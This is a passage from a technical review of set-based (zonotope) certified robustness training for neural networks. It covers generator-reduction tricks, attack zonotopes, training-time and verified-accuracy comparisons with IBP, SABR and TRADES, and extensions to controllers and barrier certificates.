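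Adding classes barely increases the cost of propagating a zonotope, because each class adds only one row to the last weight matrix. Extra classes add more work to a backward pass without loss fusion, but even the 200 rows for Tiny ImageNet are far fewer than the 12,288 generators of the ε-ball.

Lyu and colleagues timed several of these bounds on an MNIST classifier, using an older GPU. Verifying one image took an average of 0.006 seconds with IBP, 0.011 with CROWN-IBP, 0.027 with their forward linear bounds and 0.25 with CROWN. The forward bounds took only 4.5 times as long as IBP, even though each has 784 coefficients. As with set-based training on MNIST, most of the additional arithmetic adds little time because parallel hardware can do it simultaneously when the network is small. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, CROWN needed more memory than the GPU had, and it took about half an hour per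 image on a CPU.

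## Fewer generators and what the added cost buys, 2025 to 2026

On a network with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, propagating the full ε-ball of a CIFAR-10 image as a zonotope takes more than 3,000 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary forward pass. The August 2025 version of set-based training avoids nearly all of the extra arithmetic by removing the generators that activation layers add and most of those that come from the image. Koller and colleagues describe both reductions in an appendix.

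### Approximation errors as one vector

The 2025 version carries each neuron's approximation error through the network as an interval, separately from the zonotope, instead of appending a generator for it. Each linear layer multiplies the vector of error radii by |W|, as IBP does. The program joins the two parts only at the output, where each class's remaining error radius becomes one last generator. DiffAI's hybrid zonotope stores errors in the same way.

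The number of generators q then stays at n₀, the input dimension, in every hidden layer, and rises at the output to n₀ plus the number of classes. But the enclosure loses the correlations between errors, as DiffAI's does, so errors that could have cancelled in a later layer add up instead.

The errors therefore grow as fast as interval bounds from the layer where they arise onward. Koller and colleagues also use Shi and colleagues' weight initialization, which keeps interval widths roughly constant from layer to layer. This should limit the errors' growth at the start of training.

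### A zonotope made of attacks

The second reduction replaces the ε-ball. For each image x, the program computes λ adversarial attacks δ₁, …, δ_λ, for example with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes a single step and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The input set is

X = { x + (1/λ) Σᵢ δᵢ + (1/λ) Σᵢ βᵢδᵢ : every βᵢ lies in [−1, 1] }.

The zonotope's center is the average of the attacked images, and each attack contributes one generator. SABR had already replaced the ball with a small box around a single attack, but a zonotope can stretch along several attacks at once.

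With both reductions, q is λ in the hidden layers and λ plus the number of classes at the output. For the six-layer convolutional network in the 2025 experiments, a full zonotope for an MNIST image could end with about 35,000 generators. With five attacks and ten classes, the reduced zonotope ends with 15. Five is only an example, because the published hyperparameter table does not list the number of attacks.

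For the dense network with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, we calculated the multiplications in one forward pass, in millions, again with five attacks:

| Set | 784 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Full zonotope | 782.7 | 3,852.6 |
| Errors as intervals, full ε-ball | 450.6 | 3,520.5 |
| Five attacks, errors as generators | 335.9 | 339.4 |
| Both reductions | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| IBP | 1.1 | 2.3 |

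Neither reduction saves much arithmetic alone, because each leaves the other source of generators in place. Together they save more than 99 percent, and going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 only doubles the remaining arithmetic. The input dimension now affects the operation count only through the first weight matrix.

Memory use falls even more. After the first activation layer of the convolutional network, storing five generators, a center and a vector of radii takes about 0.6 megabytes per MNIST image, instead of almost 2 gigabytes for the full generator matrix.

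The table leaves out the time needed to run the attacks. Each attack takes a forward and a backward pass through the ordinary network. The attacks also need different starting points or target classes, because FGSM always gives the same result for the same starting image and loss.

### What the attack zonotope covers

The formula can be rewritten to show which inputs the network trains on. Every point of the set has the form

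x + a₁δ₁ + … + a_λδ_λ, with each aᵢ between 0 and 2/λ.

If all coefficients βᵢ are −1, the result is the unperturbed image x. If all are 1, the result is x plus twice the average attack, which can lie outside the ε-ball.

With FGSM, the set usually extends beyond the ball. If four of five attacks brighten a pixel by ε and one darkens it by ε, the center of the set moves that pixel by 0.6ε. The generators let it vary by ε on either side of that, so its change ranges from −0.4ε to 1.6ε, while the ball allows only −ε to ε. A pixel stays within the ball's limits only if equal numbers of attacks brighten and darken it, which is impossible with an odd number of attacks.

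The set can also exclude the attacked images used to build it. The point x + δ₁ requires a₁ = 1, but with five attacks a₁ is at most 0.4. With three or more linearly independent attacks, the set contains none of the attacked images.

This applies to the formula as printed, but the code may clip or rescale the set. Halving both the shift of the center and the generators would keep every point inside the ball. The overshoot doesn't make any certificate wrong, because verification uses the full ε-ball. It may help, since Gowal and colleagues often trained with a larger radius than they used for testing.

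The missing coverage is a greater concern. The attack zonotope extends in λ directions, while the ball around an MNIST image extends in 784. If a neuron is connected to all 784 pixels and has random, normally distributed weights unrelated to the attacks, its interval is about √784 = 28 times as wide over the ball as over the attack zonotope. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 111 for a Tiny ImageNet image. It is smaller for neurons that are connected to only a patch of the image or whose weights line up with the attacks.

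Narrow intervals leave fewer neurons unstable and reduce the approximation errors, as Koller and colleagues intended. But the training loss then does little to keep the network's output steady in the remaining directions, all of which the verifier checks.

### Why general order reduction doesn't help here

Order reduction is a long-established, general way to remove generators when propagating zonotopes through dynamical systems. It encloses a zonotope in another of lower order, where the order is the number of generators divided by the dimension, q/n. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses it in a baseline that predicts a system's state over up to 40 time steps. Each step's output set is the next step's input set, so generators would otherwise keep accumulating. The baseline reduces the order to 20 after every step, using Antoine Girard's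 2005 method.

Girard's method keeps the generators that a box would enclose badly and replaces the rest with a box. For example, given the generators (3, 3), (1, 0), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.2), it can keep (3, 3) and add up the absolute values of the other three. The resulting box has generators (1.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), leaving three generators instead of four. The new set contains the old one, so the enclosure stays sound.

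Soundness also limits how many generators the method can remove. A zonotope with fewer generators than dimensions is flat, so it cannot contain a ball. The ε-ball at the input has 784 generators in 784 dimensions, which is order 1, so no sound reduction can remove any of them. In the first hidden layer of the convolutional network, which has more than 21,000 neurons, the zonotope has an order of about 1.04 once the errors are included. Reducing it to order 1 would still leave more than 21,000 generators.

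Carrying errors as intervals resembles order reduction, since it encloses all error generators in a box, but it saves far more memory because it stores the box as one vector instead of a matrix. The attack zonotope is not an order reduction, because it does not contain the ball. It uses fewer than 784 generators only by giving up soundness for the full set of allowed inputs during training.

### Seconds per epoch

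Koller and colleagues timed each method on MNIST with the six-layer convolutional network and report the fastest of five runs:

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| IBP | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| TRADES | 49.6 | 8.1 |
| SABR | 52.0 | 8.5 |
| Set-based | 61.2 | 10.0 |

Set-based training took three times as long as IBP but only 18 percent longer than SABR. TRADES and SABR both run eight attack steps per weight update, so attacks take up most of their training time. Anyone with enough compute for adversarial training could also use set-based training on this network.

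The timings cover only MNIST. In the 2024 version, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 421 seconds with a dense network. No measurement shows how much the two reductions would lower that figure. Judging by the multiplication counts, CIFAR-10 should now take about twice as long per image as MNIST on comparable hidden layers.

Other recent methods add computation to SABR. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) introduces CACTUS, which trains networks to stay certifiable after pruning (removing weights) or quantization (storing them with fewer bits). CACTUS compresses the network for every batch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training took 296 minutes with SABR, 365 with CACTUS for quantization and 416 with CACTUS for pruning. At a compression level of 0.5, verified accuracy was 34.7 percent with CACTUS and 34.5 percent with SABR, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

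### Accuracy on four datasets

The main comparison also used the six-layer network. Koller and colleagues reimplemented the competing methods, checked their code by reproducing published results, trained with five random seeds and averaged the best three runs. All figures are percentages, and the values after ± are standard deviations.

| Dataset and radius | Measure | TRADES | IBP | SABR | Set-based |
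|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary accuracy | 99.40 | 97.76 | 97.94 | 98.76 |
| | Accuracy under PGD | 98.40 | 96.32 | 95.84 | 97.52 |
| | Verified accuracy | 0.00 | 95.58 ± 0.41 | 92.80 ± 3.57 | 95.89 ± 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | 82.96 | 46.54 | 54.20 | 63.87 |
| | Accuracy under PGD | 67.35 | 42.13 | 48.04 | 55.17 |
| | Verified accuracy | 0.00 | 36.83 ± 1.74 | 39.96 ± 0.30 | 37.79 ± 1.55 |
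| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary accuracy | 91.30 | 72.33 | 81.79 | 82.66 |
| | Accuracy under PGD | 78.34 | 61.27 | 63.26 | 72.35 |
| | Verified accuracy | 0.00 | 46.93 ± 3.09 | 12.62 ± 6.63 | 39.60 ± 2.39 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary accuracy | 28.14 | 9.62 | 13.74 | 16.70 |
| | Accuracy under PGD | 19.80 | 8.76 | 12.49 | 14.80 |
| | Verified accuracy | 0.00 | 2.89 ± 1.27 | 3.68 ± 0.87 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

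Set-based training had the highest verified accuracy only on MNIST, where its lead over IBP was smaller than the standard deviation. It was two percentage points behind SABR on CIFAR-10 and seven behind IBP on SVHN. If the MNIST timings also hold for SVHN, IBP trains in a third of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, set-based training failed, with a verified accuracy of 0.02 percent, or about two images in 10,000.

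It did keep more ordinary accuracy than IBP and SABR on all four datasets, and more accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, it led SABR by almost ten points in ordinary accuracy and seven under PGD. TRADES scored higher still on both measures but had no verified images. The added computation therefore produced a compromise between adversarial and interval-based training rather than more provable robustness.

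The Tiny ImageNet result is consistent with a gap in coverage between training and verification. Verification covers changes to all 12,288 coordinates, while training stretched the set along a few attack directions. SABR's boxes were also small, with a tenth of the full radius on CIFAR-10, but they extended in every direction. This explanation is untested, since the only published comparison of input sets used MNIST.

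All the verified accuracies are low for the field. Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with carefully tuned IBP at the same radius and certified 54.2 percent of the images using intervals alone. That is 16 points more than set-based training achieved, with less computation per image in both training and verification. Koller and colleagues point out that they used smaller networks than most of the literature and report averages instead of best runs. But their best set-based run on CIFAR-10 reached 39.4 percent, less than two points above the average, so averaging explains only a little of the gap. The table supports a ranking under one setup, but it is weaker evidence of how set-based training would compare with well-tuned alternatives on larger networks.

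### How much comes from the zonotopes?

To isolate the effect of the enclosure, Koller and colleagues kept the set-based loss and changed only how they propagated the set. These are the verified accuracies on MNIST, in percent:

| Propagation during training | Three-layer network | Six-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes with the chord's slope | 96.13 ± 0.13 | 97.08 ± 0.08 |
| Zonotopes with Singh's enclosure | 94.44 ± 2.57 | 96.88 ± 0.19 |
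| Intervals | 95.35 ± 0.27 | 95.96 ± 0.21 |

Zonotopes beat intervals by about one point on both networks. This is the clearest evidence that the tighter enclosure helps training, but it comes from the easiest dataset and a small radius, a setting where Jovanović and colleagues had also found that zonotopes could beat intervals.

The advantage over Singh's enclosure is less certain. On the three-layer network, the best runs were close, at 96.25 and 96.04 percent, so poor individual runs must account for most of the difference in the averages. Any difference is also odd, because these are ReLU networks and DeepZ's rule for an unstable ReLU uses the same slope as the chord. Elsewhere in the paper, however, "Singh's enclosure" means the rule for s-shaped curves, which gives an unstable ReLU a slope of 0 and so removes the shared generators from the neuron's output. If the experiment used this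 rule, it compared the chord with a weaker enclosure than the one DeepZ applies to ReLUs.

The six-layer result of 97.08 percent is also higher than the 95.89 percent in the main comparison, which used the same architecture and dataset. Some other setting must have differed between the two experiments, and it affected the result about as much as the choice between zonotopes and intervals did.

On MNIST, replacing the full ε-ball with the FGSM zonotope reduced the number of generators without lowering the three-layer network's verified accuracy, which was 93.83 percent with the ball and 94.03 percent with the zonotope. The gain is tiny but several times the standard deviation. Ordinary accuracy was practically identical.

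### The weight of the robustness term

The parameter τ sets how strongly the loss penalizes the size of the output set. On the three-layer network, changing τ had a larger effect than either ablation above. A dash means no result was published.

| τ | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, verified | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.87 | 89.40 | 61.42 | 31.98 |
| 0.005 | – | – | 59.95 | 38.50 |
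| 0.01 | 98.74 | 93.45 | 59.29 | 39.59 |
| 0.05 | – | – | 56.75 | 41.10 |
| 0.1 | 97.57 | 94.03 | 54.90 | 41.57 |
| 0.2 | 97.17 | 93.70 | 50.53 | 40.08 |
| 0.3 | 96.59 | 88.91 | 45.55 | 36.13 |

With τ = 0, the loss has no size penalty, but the verifier still certified 89 percent of the MNIST images. Two mechanisms could explain this. The center of the input set is the average attack, so training on the center alone is a form of adversarial training. Every unstable ReLU also shifts the center by half its approximation error, so the loss depends on the interval widths even without the penalty. Adding the penalty raises the certified share by up to five percentage points on MNIST and up to ten on CIFAR-10.

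The six-layer CIFAR-10 network used τ = 0.005, which favors ordinary accuracy. On the three-layer network, τ = 0.1 gave 54.9 percent ordinary accuracy, 47.9 percent accuracy under PGD and 41.6 percent verified accuracy. SABR's six-layer network had nearly the same ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD, but its verified accuracy was lower, at 40.0 percent. A different τ might therefore have reversed the ranking on CIFAR-10. However, the comparison is uneven because approximation errors accumulate less in a shallow network, and there is no SABR result for the three-layer network.

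A smaller output set also does not necessarily make a classifier more robust. On the first 1,000 MNIST test images, the output sets of the set-based network had an average size of 1.85, compared with 4.77 for IBP and 276 for TRADES. But the largest radius that Koller and colleagues could verify, found by binary search for each image, averaged 0.178 for the set-based network and 0.186 for IBP. One possible reason is that halving all of a network's outputs halves the size of its output set, which lowers the penalty without changing any predictions.

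### One pass or a long search

All these verified accuracies come from one zonotope pass over the full ε-ball of each test image. If the enclosure contains an output where a wrong class scores highest, the image counts as unverified, and the verifier does not split the problem and try again. This took 30 minutes for 10,000 MNIST images, compared with the 34 hours that Koller and colleagues cite for branch-and-bound verification.

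That contrast uses the slow end of the range. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports the time to train and certify networks with its method AD-CERT, using a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Converted to hours:

| Dataset and radius | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 | 72.5 |
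| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 | 42.8 |

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the same setting as in the set-based experiments, certification took 13 minutes, less than half as long as the zonotope passes. The hardware and networks differ, but the method was evidently fast on these easy images, even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller radius, it took three days. The running time of a single zonotope pass is predictable for any network.

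The drawback is that verification leaves many images undecided. On SVHN, the set-based network withstood PGD on 72 percent of the images, but the zonotope pass verified only 40 percent. The other 32 percent may or may not be robust. On CIFAR-10, the undecided share was 17 percent for set-based training, 8 percent for SABR and 5 percent for IBP. A stronger verifier might therefore add more certified images for the set-based network than for SABR or IBP. It might also improve SABR's poor SVHN result, as Koller and colleagues suggest, since SABR's design assumes such a verifier. They report no branch-and-bound results that would settle either question.

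### Controllers with a handful of inputs

Many control problems have fewer than ten inputs, so the ε-ball contributes few generators. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for such problems. One network, the actor, chooses an action from the observed state, and a second, the critic, estimates the total future reward. Set-based training encloses all actions the actor could choose if sensor noise changed each state variable by up to ε, and penalizes the logarithm of the enclosure's width.

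The critic can train on single points or on sets as well. The times for ten training epochs, in seconds, were:

| Task | State variables | Ordinary | Attack-based | Set-based actor | Set-based actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor altitude | 2 | 1.58 | 1.98–2.10 | 2.77 | 7.92 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1.82 | 2.02–2.04 | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Navigation | 4 | 2.35 | 2.84–2.89 | 4.35 | 12.43 |

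Training with a set-based actor took less than twice as long as ordinary training, and using sets for the critic as well almost tripled that time. The slowdown comes from the generators added at the activations, not from the few state variables. The quadrotor's actor has hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs and a tanh output, so two input generators can grow to 99. When the critic trains on sets, the program must also store whole sets of actions in a buffer for up to a million past steps, and Wendl and colleagues name memory as a remaining problem. Carrying the errors as intervals would address the generators added at the activations, whereas attack zonotopes would save almost nothing.

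They evaluated the controllers by enclosing all states the system could reach and computing a lower bound on the worst-case reward. As the noise grew, both set-based variants kept better bounds than ordinary training, while the two attack-based methods did no better than ordinary training. The variant with only a set-based actor was the most robust at high noise but overly cautious at low noise, where its quadrotor flew more slowly to its target. Training the critic on sets as well mostly removed this drawback. For these small controllers, set-based training took seconds longer but gave guarantees that attack-based training did not.

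### When a zero loss is a proof

The set-based loss for images is not an upper bound on the worst case, so a separate verifier has to run after training. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues built a loss that makes this step unnecessary. A barrier certificate is a function B of a system's state that proves the system never enters an unsafe region. B must be positive on all unsafe states, at most zero on all initial states, and decreasing over time wherever it equals zero. A trajectory that starts where B is at most zero can therefore never reach a state where B is positive.

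The loss uses enclosures of B over the unsafe and the initial states and penalizes any bound on the wrong side of zero. For the third condition, the program repeatedly splits the state space, discards pieces where B cannot be zero, covers the rest with zonotopes, and encloses the rate at which B changes on each zonotope. Training stops when the total loss reaches zero, which proves all three conditions because every enclosure is sound.

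One iteration takes on the order of N · n_max² · q · k operations for N covering zonotopes and a network with k layers, plus N evaluations of the system's equations, so the method is fast only if N stays small. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initializations for each. Every run succeeded, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. Their method was the fastest on nine of the systems. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second, while three other tools took 25.6 to 67.8 seconds. On the system where it took 19 seconds, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds.

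The networks that Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared are tiny, with at most ten hidden neurons. The perfect success rate depended on choosing the architecture and the amount of splitting for each system. On a linear system with four variables, a purely linear network succeeded in every run, while deeper networks succeeded in 30 to 90 percent of runs. The linear network never succeeded on the hardest nonlinear system.

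*From Points to Sets* (2026) uses the chord enclosure with its exact tanh errors for another safety check. This check takes place in a latent space, where a network represents the system's state in compressed form. The paper uses the zonotopes only for verification.

### Exact sets instead of enclosures

*Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) avoids approximation errors altogether. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which are different from DiffAI's sets of the same name. In Chung and Kousik's version, some coefficients can take any value between −1 and 1, others can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations relate them. Each two-valued coefficient can switch between the active and inactive pieces of a ReLU. These hybrid zonotopes can therefore exactly represent the L-shaped output that no ordinary zonotope can match, and the output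 set of any ReLU network whose input set is a hybrid zonotope.

When the output set is exact, the hard part is checking it rather than computing it. Checking whether the set touches an unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose two-valued coefficients can produce exponentially many cases. To train the network, Chung and Kousik differentiate through the solution of this program, which requires inverting matrices whose size grows linearly with the number of neurons. Textbook inversion takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix size, so doubling the number of neurons makes this step take about eight times as long.

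Chung and Kousik tested networks with up to 240 neurons. The first layer of the six-layer MNIST network alone has about 90 times as many neurons as the largest network they trained. They used their method to train a controller that keeps a system inside a given region and to plan safe paths. The method handles input sets and unsafe regions with dents or separate parts, which a single zonotope can only cover loosely. It works only for fully connected ReLU networks and is sensitive to its hyperparameters. They suggest finding another way to compute the gradients.
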